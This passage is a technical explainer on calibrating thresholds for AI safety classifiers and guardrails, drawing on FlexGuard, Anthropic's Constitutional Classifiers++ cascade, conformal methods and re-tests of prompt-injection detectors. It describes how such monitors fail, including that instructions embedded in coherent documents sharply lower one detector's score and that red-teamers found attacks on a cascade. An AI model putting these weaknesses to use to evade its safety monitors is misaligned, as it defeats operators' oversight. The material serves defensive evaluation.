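Companies also need to move a threshold when their policy becomes stricter or looser. Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard for this purpose. It scores each prompt or response from 0 to 100, and the score is intended to reflect both whether there is harm and how severe it is.

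The researchers had a large language model score training examples against a written rubric with five 20-point bands, from benign to extreme. They then corrected the scores using the examples' existing labels, compressing scores for items labelled safe into the range 0 to 40 and scores for items labelled unsafe into 40 to 100. A score of 70 therefore became 28 if the item was labelled safe and 82 if it was labelled unsafe. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores and the type of harm.

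The rubric's own thresholds require no further data and are 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. Alternatively, a developer can collect a small set of examples labelled under the policy, try every threshold on them, and keep the one with the highest F1. The researchers reserved 400 labelled items for choosing the threshold this way and compared the two methods on separate test data.

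| F1 (%) on the test data | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| Prompts, thresholds from labelled set | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| Responses, rubric thresholds | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| Responses, thresholds from labelled set | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 80.3 |

Tuning the threshold on the labelled set improved the average by about 1.5 points, with the largest gain on responses under the loose policy. Under the moderate policy, the tuned threshold did slightly worse than the rubric. Tuning may not have helped there because the training scores already divide safe from unsafe at 40.

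The rubric thresholds also did well against other models, averaging 80.3 on prompts compared with 75.1 for Qwen3Guard, even though the researchers tuned Qwen3Guard's thresholds on labelled data. But the benchmark's annotators used the same severity rubric that FlexGuard learned. A company with its own definition of "moderate" would lose that advantage and have more reason to label a few hundred examples. It could also use those examples to set thresholds by a budget or a cost ratio instead of the default, which is the best F1.

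### Separate harms, graded actions

A service that screens for several harms can give each its own score and threshold. One threshold rarely suits them all, because the cost condition depends on how bad a miss is and how rare the harm is, and both vary from harm to harm.

These two differences can cancel out, so a very severe harm justifies a low threshold only if its severity outweighs its rarity. Suppose the invented service adds a classifier for weapons questions with the same detection and false-positive rates, and that missing a weapons question is as bad as 1,000 false flags. If such questions made up 0.1% of traffic, the best threshold would be 0.3. If they made up only 0.001%, each extra catch would come with 100 times as many false flags, and the best threshold would be 0.7. It would return to 0.3 if a miss were as bad as 100,000 false flags.

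False positives also add up when each harm has its own classifier. Ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.2% of benign messages could together flag up to 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Operators can also set several thresholds on one score and attach a different action to each. The invented service might do this:

| Invented example: score | Action | Messages per day | Share harmful |
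|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Block | 800 | 75% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Send to human review | 1,998 | 10% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Answer, but log for later study | 8,092 | 1.2% |
| Up to 0.5 | Answer | 989,110 | 0.01% |

How much a false flag matters relative to a miss differs at each boundary, because a false flag that only creates a log entry harms the user far less than a refusal. The width of the review band also has to suit the number of reviewers. A review can lead to a warning or a ban, but it can stop an answer only if the user waits for the reviewer.

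Adding tiers doesn't necessarily improve on one well-chosen threshold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, 2026) used Jev to guard a small language model and tested it on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which contained alarming words. With a single threshold of 0.5, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. They then tried a tiered system that answered prompts scoring below 0.3, blocked those scoring 0.9 or higher, and generated answers to the rest for Jev to check. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 4.0%, but the share of harmful prompts answered rose to 5.6%.

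For a fair comparison, the researchers raised the single threshold to 0.765 to match the tiers' 4.0% refusal rate. It then let through 4.6% of harmful prompts, fewer than the tiers did. Retuning all the tier boundaries lowered the tiered system's figure to 3.9%, but this small advantage disappeared on held-out prompts. Both systems also refused 14% of the harmless held-out prompts, above the 10% limit.

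The middle tier's check kept some harmless questions, such as "What is suicide?", from being blocked. But Jev read the answer without the question. Attackers had exploited the same gap in Anthropic's older output classifier. A check that reads both the question and the answer might do better.

### Constitutional Classifiers++: a budget and a permissive first stage

The fullest public account of a company setting its thresholds is Cunningham and colleagues' paper on Anthropic's guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version, published in 2025, was hard to deploy because it refused 0.38% of production traffic and added about 23% to computing costs.

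The team first chose a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, then set the thresholds so that the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier each refused at that rate. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair.

To reduce that, they used a two-stage cascade. A smaller classifier reads everything, and when it flags an exchange, it sends it to a larger classifier instead of causing a refusal. They set the second stage's threshold by a limit on flags, 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. For the first stage, they used something close to a detection floor, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of Anthropic's internal red-teaming examples. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

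A permissive first stage can produce few false flags overall if a second classifier checks the messages it escalates. In the invented service, a first-stage threshold of 0.3 would escalate 960 harmful and 49,950 benign messages a day. Suppose that a second, larger classifier, which processes only this 5% of traffic, flags 95% of the harmful messages and 1% of the benign ones. The cascade then detects 91.2% of harmful messages with about 500 false flags, while the first classifier alone, at a threshold of 0.5, detects 90% with 9,990. The second classifier never receives the 40 harmful messages that the first stage passes, so the cascade's detection rate cannot exceed that of the first stage.

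In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. It includes the probe because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. In earlier experiments with such combinations, the team had tuned the weights on test data.

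The team ran this system in shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million queries would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so more than 99% of escalated queries would still get an answer.

The researchers also paid red-teamers to find attacks that worked across eight weapons-related questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it drew an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, as measured by a grading rubric.

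| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused | Computation, older pair = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

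No one in the program found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. Participants had found no such attack on the cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the program later found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The final system's lead in the table is based on a count of one vulnerability. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade, and if queries were independent, red-teamers would still find no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. The team also changed the test for the cascade and the final system, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. These changes probably made the test harder for the systems to pass, which counts in the newer systems' favor.

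The refusal column also shows that calibrating a threshold on one dataset only roughly controls the refusal rate on live traffic. The first three systems all used a calibration of 0.1% on WildChat, yet they refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. The cascade's rate was lower partly because an exchange had to pass the first stage's threshold before the second could refuse it. That doesn't explain the exchange classifier's rate of 0.038%, about half the older pair's rate under the same calibration. Presumably, WildChat users and Claude users ask different things, and this difference affects each classifier's refusal rate differently.

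These thresholds led to fewer refusals than planned, which was the more convenient error. But an operator willing to refuse 0.1% of live traffic could have lowered them and caught more attacks.

### Searching over settings automatically

A guardrail often has settings besides its threshold, such as safety instructions in the main model's prompt, and the best threshold may depend on them. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched over such combinations automatically. He switched each of four safety instructions on or off for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, and combined these with three filter settings: no filter, a threshold of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8. He tested each of the 48 configurations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign prompts.

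He then searched the same space with Optuna, a program that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. It ran 24 trials with only 10 prompts of each type, and he then retested the best five configurations on all 150 prompts. Optuna minimized a weighted sum in which the success rates of malware requests and jailbreaks counted for 40% each, and harmful answers to benign prompts and delay counted for 10% each. It took roughly an eighth of the time to find configurations about as good as the best of the 48. The favored configuration combined safety instructions with the 0.5 filter.

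The quick trials used 720 prompts and the full search used 7,200, which matches the paper's description of the saving as about ten times fewer evaluations. With the retests included, the total rises to 1,470 prompts, about a fifth of the full search.

The search was efficient, but the measurements that guided it were weak. Without safety instructions, malware requests succeeded 44% of the time with the filter at 0.5 and 38% at 0.8. A higher threshold blocks less, so the success rate should have been higher at 0.8. The gap is three prompts out of 50, and the model generated new answers for each configuration, so chance could easily explain it.

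The same classifier also served as both filter and judge. At 0.5, the filter replaced every answer it scored as harmful with a stock refusal, but the classifier still counted 44% of the final malware exchanges as harmful. It reads the prompt along with the answer, so it was probably marking many of the refusals as harmful. The benign measure is flawed too, because it counts harmful-looking answers to benign prompts and does not directly count harmless requests that the guardrail refused. Abdulkadir acknowledges the small samples and the double use of the classifier, and presents the work as a proof of concept.

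The weighted sum again hides a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. With these weights, one percentage point less malware success counts as much as four points more on the benign measure, and Abdulkadir notes that he picked the weights by hand. A search can instead set a limit on one error rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for guards that return no usable score, where only the wording of the guard's instructions can be adjusted. Its method, CRISP, generates new instructions using feedback on their risk, and accepts a version only if a statistical test on calibration data supports the claim that the risk is below the chosen limit. This is harder than moving a threshold because the effect of rewording an instruction is hard to predict. The next version may catch more harmful content, block more benign content, or do neither.

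## How many test examples a threshold needs

The invented service capped false positives at 0.2%, so it chose a threshold of 0.7, where the classifier flagged 20 of the 10,000 benign prompts. Another 10,000 prompts from the same source might easily have given 15 or 26 false positives. How precisely a team can estimate a low error rate depends mostly on how many errors it has seen, and even a large corpus may contain only a few.

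### Intervals around low rates

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For 20 false positives in 10,000, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs from 0.12% to 0.31%. A corpus of this size would produce 20 or more false positives only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.12%, and 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.31%.

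| Invented example: threshold | False positives in 10,000 | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | False flags per day at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 46,000 to 54,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.81% to 1.2% | 8,100 to 12,100 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.12% to 0.31% | 1,200 to 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.002% to 0.07% | 24 to 720 |

The strictest threshold has the least certain false positive rate relative to its size. At a threshold of 0.9, the expected precision on live traffic was 75%, but this estimate was based on only two false positives, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 45% to 96%.

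The relative width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of errors. It is roughly plus or minus 44% for 20 errors, 20% for 100 and 10% for 400. To estimate a rate of 0.2% to within a tenth of its value, a team would need about 200,000 benign prompts.

### When no errors appear

If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent benign prompts is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

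$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero false positives in 10,000 prompts means a rate below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided interval like those in the table would be about 3.7/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none of them loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the protective drug is below 31%. A trial of seven patients is large enough to rule out a very high rate, but too small to show that a treatment is safe.

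The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug side effects, but n is then the size of the subgroup. If the classifier, at a threshold of 0.9, flags none of the invented corpus's 200 prompts about network testing, that shows only that the flag rate for such prompts is below 1.5%, however many other prompts the corpus contains. For any count of zero, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also suggests asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the events.

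### Setting the threshold from ranked benign scores

A team can allow for this uncertainty when it sets the threshold, but matching the target rate on the calibration data isn't enough. With 10,000 benign calibration prompts and a maximum false-positive rate of 0.2%, that method would leave 20 prompts above the threshold. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li simulated the method on 1,000 datasets with a 5% target, and the true rate met the target only about half the time. Averaging the rate over five subsets of the data did no better.

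Conformal prediction, a family of methods based on ranks, makes a small correction. A new benign prompt from the same source is equally likely to land in any of 10,001 places in the ranking. If the team leaves 19 calibration prompts above the threshold, the new prompt gets a flag only if it lands in one of the top 20 places. The chance of that is 20/10,001, just under 0.2%. Leaving 20 above would make it 21/10,001, or 0.21%. For a target α and n benign scores, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the threshold as the score at this rank, counting from the lowest:

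$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

This rule keeps the rate at or below the target on average over all the calibration sets the team could have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average is little help to a company with only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky one. They also give the distribution of the true rate. With 10,000 calibration prompts and a 0.2% target, the true rate is between 0.13% and 0.28% for nine calibration sets in ten, and it exceeds the target for 47% of all sets. With the obvious method, it exceeds the target for 56%, so the correction changes little here.

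Tong, Feng and Li's "umbrella algorithm" gives a stronger guarantee, that the true rate will exceed the target for at most a chosen share δ of calibration sets, such as 5%. It picks the lowest rank k for which:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{n-j} \le \delta$$

The calculation starts from the ideal threshold, which exactly 0.2% of all benign prompts would exceed. The team doesn't know where it is, but on average 20 of its 10,000 calibration scores will lie above it. If the team leaves 12 scores above its own threshold, that threshold is too low only when 12 or fewer scores lie above the ideal one, which happens 3.9% of the time. With 13 scores, the chance rises to 6.6%, so the team can leave at most 12.

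Requiring the extra confidence lowers detection somewhat. With 12 scores left above the threshold, the true false-positive rate averages 0.13%, about a third below the allowed rate. On the invented corpus, the threshold would rise from 0.7 to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, where detection is between 80% and 60%.

The same reasoning gives the smallest usable sample. The strictest threshold the ranking can supply is the highest benign score, with nothing above it. That threshold is too low only if all n scores fall below the ideal one, which has probability (1−α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives:

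$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With δ at 5%, the minimum is 59 benign examples for a 5% target, 299 for 1%, 1,497 for 0.2% and 2,995 for 0.1%. This is the rule of three solved for n.

A team that tests only the minimum number of benign prompts gets a threshold that is higher than necessary. With 2,995 prompts and a 0.1% target, the single highest-scoring benign prompt sets the threshold, and the true false-positive rate averages only 0.03%. More data lets the team lower the threshold without weakening the guarantee.

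| Benign calibration prompts, target 0.2% | Left above threshold, average rule | Left above threshold, 95% confidence rule | Average true rate under the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | Not possible | – |
| 1,500 | 2 | 0 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 12 | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | 199 | 176 | 0.18% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. Its illustration uses a 10% target error rate, at which 1,000 examples include about 100 errors. At a 0.1% target, they would include about one. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true error rate depends on the number of examples times the target rate, so matching the illustration's precision at 0.1% takes about 100,000 examples.

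In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested an average rule and a high-confidence rule on language models. In one experiment, Llama Guard rescored red-team conversations after each turn, and the researchers limited the share of safe conversations flagged at any point. Calibrating on whole conversations accounts for the way false flags build up over many messages. Both rules kept false alarms under control. On a separate task, spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems, the average rule caught more errors, as expected from its looser threshold. But the paper lists false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%, so its results are weak evidence about targets near 0.1%.

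### ConformalGuard

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the average rule to email filtering in *ConformalGuard*. They collected 39,935 public emails and used three models to score each one for suspiciousness. They trained BERT for the task, but only prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They set aside 2,000 legitimate emails for the conformal threshold. For comparison, they chose an ordinary threshold on a separate validation set that included 1,705 legitimate emails. The target was a 1% false-positive rate. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones, mostly spam.

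| Model | Distinct scores | False positives, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For Claude, false positives fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and recall fell by 6.3 points. GPT-4o lost so much recall that Bista and colleagues would reject it for this use. It produced only ten distinct scores, so no threshold could give a false positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. When the researchers ran GPT-4o three times per email with some randomness and averaged the results, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and the conformal threshold gave 73.2% recall with 0.5% false positives.

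The finite-sample correction probably explains little of Claude's improvement. A threshold that really flags 4% of legitimate email would flag about 68 of the 1,705 such emails in the validation set. It could flag no more than 17 and still meet the 1% target, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. More likely, the ordinary method mishandled the large groups of emails with identical scores, or the validation emails differed from the test emails. Counting the flags at each of Claude's 11 scores might have fixed most of the problem.

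Bista and colleagues also varied the number of calibration emails for BERT. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for 100 emails, 0.3 for 500 and 0.2 for 1,000. The standard deviation they report for the full 2,000 is zero because there is only one way to choose all 2,000 emails. A fresh set would give a somewhat different rate. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, which is reasonable for a 1% target but too few for a much lower one.

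The guarantee assumes that the calibration emails and later legitimate emails are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Without exchangeability, a new email is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking. When BERT's calibration and test emails came from different archives, its false-positive rate reached 2.1%. The high-confidence rule also requires the examples to be independent.

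The way a team collects benign examples can break the assumption that they represent live traffic, even before launch. Bista and colleagues note that "confirmed legitimate" emails are often ones that a system has already cleared. If an earlier filter cleared them, the benign emails most likely to get high scores are missing, and the threshold will be too low. The ranks also apply only to the scorer that produced them, so the team must finish all changes to the classifier and its prompt before scoring the calibration set.

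### Harmful examples need their own count

The confidence interval for the detection rate depends only on the harmful examples, so adding benign prompts does not narrow it. If the classifier catches 800 of 1,000 attacks, the 95% interval is about 77% to 82%. If those attacks are split evenly across 20 families, each family has only 50, and catching 40 of them gives an interval of 66% to 90%.

The ranking rules also work for a detection floor, with harmful scores in place of benign ones. Guaranteeing 95% detection with 95% confidence takes at least 59 harmful examples, and guaranteeing 99% takes at least 299. The invented service met its 95% floor with a threshold of 0.3, which missed 40 of 1,000 harmful prompts. The average rule allows up to 49 misses, but the 95% confidence rule allows only 38, so the team would have to lower the threshold slightly and accept even more than 49,950 false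 flags a day. Kezins and colleagues caught all 100 of their harmful items at their threshold, but its true miss rate could still be almost 3%, even for attacks of exactly the same sort.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors from safe data alone in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, but still needed unsafe examples to measure how well the detectors worked.

### Near-duplicates

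The sample sizes above count independent examples. Suppose the 10,000 benign prompts in the invented corpus are really 2,000 templates, each in five slightly reworded versions. If the classifier always treats the five versions alike, the corpus has only 2,000 independent examples. The 20 false positives then come from only four templates, and the interval widens from 0.12%–0.31% to 0.05%–0.51%. The corpus also falls below the 2,995 examples needed for a 0.1% target.

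Usually the versions agree only partly. If each template has m versions and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the effective sample size is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 prompts are worth about 3,300.

Bista and colleagues removed emails with identical text, then 16 more that matched another email after they standardized the formatting. Neither step would catch emails that reword the same template. A team can group prompts by similarity, or by the author or template they came from, and count the groups.

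Repeated messages do no harm when a team samples live messages at random and several users have typed the same thing. Each message is then an independent draw, and deleting the repeats would make the corpus less representative of live traffic.

### Label errors

Suppose annotators mislabelled 50 harmful prompts as benign, 0.5% of the 10,000 prompts labelled benign in the invented corpus. If these 50 score like other harmful prompts, a threshold of 0.7 flags 40 of them, and the team records each correct flag as a false positive. The measured false-positive rate would then be 0.4%, four times a target of 0.1%, even if the classifier never flagged a truly benign prompt.

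The damage is worse if the team sets its threshold from this corpus. For a 0.1% target, the average rule allows nine "benign" prompts above the threshold, so at least 41 of the 50 mislabelled prompts must fall at or below it. A threshold that misses 41 of 50 harmful prompts detects about 18% of them. Real mislabelled prompts are probably more borderline and score lower, so the loss would usually be smaller.

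*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same effect in general outlier detection. Unnoticed outliers in the supposedly clean data often push the false-positive rate well below its target and reduce detection, sometimes substantially. The false-positive rate can instead exceed its target if those outliers score lower than the clean items.

Annotators rarely need to recheck all 10,000 labels, because only the highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold. They could re-read the 200 highest-scoring prompts labelled benign, without seeing the scores. They should also re-read the high-scoring prompts labelled harmful, since some may be benign prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged. If they check only the benign labels, every correction removes an apparent false positive, so the measured false positive rate can only fall.

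## Checking whether a threshold holds on new data

A false-positive rate measured on benign prompts from one source is reliable only for further prompts from that source, no matter how many the team collects. Live traffic usually differs from that source, and attackers change their methods. To check whether a threshold still works, the team can keep it fixed, apply it to labelled prompts from a different source, and count the false positives and missed attacks again.

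### Freezing the threshold

Freezing the threshold means not adjusting it after seeing the new data. Suppose the invented service applies its threshold of 0.7 to two new sources, each with 1,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts.

| Invented example, threshold frozen at 0.7 | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Detection rate after re-tuning to 0.2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test corpus | 80% | 0.2% | 80% |
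| Source A | 60% | 0.02% | 79% |
| Source B | 60% | 1% | 35% |

Detection falls to 60% on both source A and source B, but for different reasons. The classifier gives everything from source A lower scores, so lowering the threshold restores nearly all the lost detection. On source B, the classifier has become worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones, which changing the threshold can't fix.

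Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran this check on detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text an AI system reads. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 benign prompts from one public dataset, then applied it unchanged to other data. ProtectAI-v2 and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are released detectors, and the judge is Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model prompted to look for injections. "Direct" attacks come from the dataset used to set the thresholds. "Hijack" attacks are instructions at the end of an ordinary document that change the AI's output, for instance by making it answer in emoji.

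| Detector | Attacks | Detected, frozen threshold | Benign items flagged, frozen threshold | Detected, re-tuned to 1% false positives | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Direct | 45% | 1.0% | 45% | 0.882 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Hijack | 31% | 39.7% | 1% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Direct | 47% | 1.0% | 47% | 0.942 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Jailbreaks | 99% | 16.6% | Not reported | 0.993 |
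| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Scams and misinformation in documents | 78% | 14.5% | 32% | 0.894 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Hijack | 31% | 14.5% | 4% | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Direct | 69% | 1.0% | 69% | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Hijack | 20% | 0.1% | Not reported | 0.909 |

The 1% calibration is based on about four flagged prompts, so the true false-positive rate on direct prompts could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%. That range is far too narrow to explain rates of 14.5% or 39.7%.

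The jailbreak row shows why both error rates matter. Biswas describes the released detectors as strong on jailbreaks, and Prompt Guard caught 99% of them. But it also flagged one in six benign prompts in the same dataset, a false positive rate few operators would accept.

New data can also give misleading results if its labels don't match what the detector is meant to catch. Biswas first counted every planted instruction in his document dataset as an attack, including requests to recommend a book. A detector is arguably right not to flag such a request, so he removed those categories and measured again.

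A team can't use how different the new data looks to predict how much detection will drop. Biswas trained a separate classifier to tell direct attacks from each of the other kinds, and it was almost perfect in every case, including on the jailbreaks that the detectors caught easily.

### Ranking failure or a misplaced threshold

The two error rates at the frozen threshold are sometimes enough to diagnose the problem. If detection has fallen and false positives have risen by more than chance would explain, the guardrail's ranking of prompts has got worse, because raising the threshold to remove the extra false positives can only lower detection further. If one rate has improved and the other has worsened, the threshold may simply be in the wrong place. To check, the team re-tunes it on the new benign prompts to the original false-positive rate and compares detection with the original figure.

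If only the attacks have changed, re-tuning to the same false-positive rate gives the same threshold, because the benign scores have not changed. The team can recover detection only by accepting more false positives or improving the classifier.

The re-tuned figure is useful for diagnosis but doesn't predict performance on new data, because the threshold is set on the same benign prompts used to score it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), another re-test of injection detectors, reports detection at 1% false positives this way and notes that the method favors the detectors.

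On hijack attacks, ProtectAI-v2's area under the ROC curve was below 0.5, meaning it tended to score benign documents higher than attacks. It detected fewer hijack attacks than direct attacks while flagging 40 times as many benign items. Re-tuning raised its threshold to the top of the scale, where it caught about 1% of hijack attacks.

Another experiment by Biswas suggests a cause. ProtectAI-v2 gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside documents. The score was 0.007 when the instructions were surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text, but 0.600 with the same length of meaningless padding. Placing an instruction in an innocent document evidently lowers this detector's score, an effect that could not have shown up in the standalone prompts used to set its threshold.

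Prompt Guard's threshold is probably set too low for jailbreaks. Its area under the curve of 0.993 suggests that a higher threshold would remove most of the false positives and keep most of the detections. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 32% of scams and misinformation, compared with 47% of direct attacks, so its ranking got worse but did not fail completely. Biswas's conclusion that no threshold makes the released detectors work on attacks inside documents is too sweeping for this case.

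He attributes the judge's failure on hijack attacks purely to threshold placement, because its area under the ROC curve was still 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of benign documents. The threshold was certainly too strict, but he gives no detection rate after re-tuning. If the scores for attacks and benign documents followed bell curves of equal width, that area would correspond to about 33% detection at 1% false positives, less than half the 69% on direct attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the detectors with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false-positive rates, so a high area is weak evidence that re-tuning will work.

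A misplaced threshold is easy to fix only if the operator can tell the sources apart. In the invented example, if source A needs a threshold of 0.5, using 0.5 for all traffic would raise false positives on the original kind of prompt from 0.2% to 1%. If source A is email and the rest is chat, say, the operator could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each.

### Confident mistakes

Biswas mainly examines how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. Missed attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Low scores were partly inevitable, because a missed attack must score below the threshold and the released detectors' thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028, but most missed attacks scored well below the threshold. Sending inputs with medium scores to human reviewers would therefore catch few of these attacks.

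The usual calibration error, the average gap between scores and the actual share of attacks, can be low despite this problem. Prompt Guard's error on scams and misinformation in documents was 0.062, but a detector that scored every item zero would have had an error of just 0.072, because only 60 of the 838 items were attacks.

Biswas reports an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. This is the average distance between an attack's score and 1, so even a perfectly calibrated detector would have some error, because some attacks look harmless. Still, an error this large is a useful warning that the detector scored most attacks near zero.

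### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

One new dataset may be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-dataset-out testing treats each of a team's datasets as the new one in turn:

1. Record which dataset each labelled prompt came from.
2. Set one whole dataset aside.
3. Train the classifier on the other datasets and choose the threshold on them too.
4. Apply both to the dataset set aside, and record the detection and false-positive rates.
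5. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, and report each result separately.

A team that can't retrain its classifier can still do this for the threshold alone.

The more common method pools all the datasets, shuffles the prompts and holds back a random share for testing. This test is easier to pass because every dataset contributes to both training and testing, so a classifier can do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. If all the emails in the pool come from a benign dataset, the classifier can label every test email correctly by treating all emails as harmless, but it could then miss an attack sent by email.

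Shuffling also puts near-copies on both sides of the split. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a layered injection filter, groups near-copies and keeps each group on one side. Its 25,000 prompts form only 21,807 groups.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much test results depend on how the data are split. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The area under the ROC curve was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

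The gap is clearer in error rates at a threshold of 0.5. On Enron, a collection of ordinary company emails, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails when other Enron emails were in its training data and 17.4% when none were. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, the same change raised the share of attempts the probe missed from 0.5% to 20.6%. On SafeGuard, another dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

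### Dataset shortcuts

In Fomin's collection, a simple classifier identified the source dataset for 96.6% of prompts, against 5.6% for guessing. He merged two similar datasets for the leave-one-out test, and 11 of the resulting 17 were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so in those a prompt's source revealed its label. That doesn't fully explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of labels.

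To find the shortcuts, he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally matching one concept. He trained a probe on these features and compared each feature's weight with its weight when one dataset was missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe, and the numerator is its weight when dataset i is left out. A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if the value was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts by that definition. The count was 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

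Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard remedies came close to eliminating the gap. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Other features probably carry the same information about the source.

His results include both ranking failures and misplaced thresholds. The area of 0.912 reflects both, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled area falls even when each ranks its own dataset well. The areas for individual mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so ranking did fail on some.

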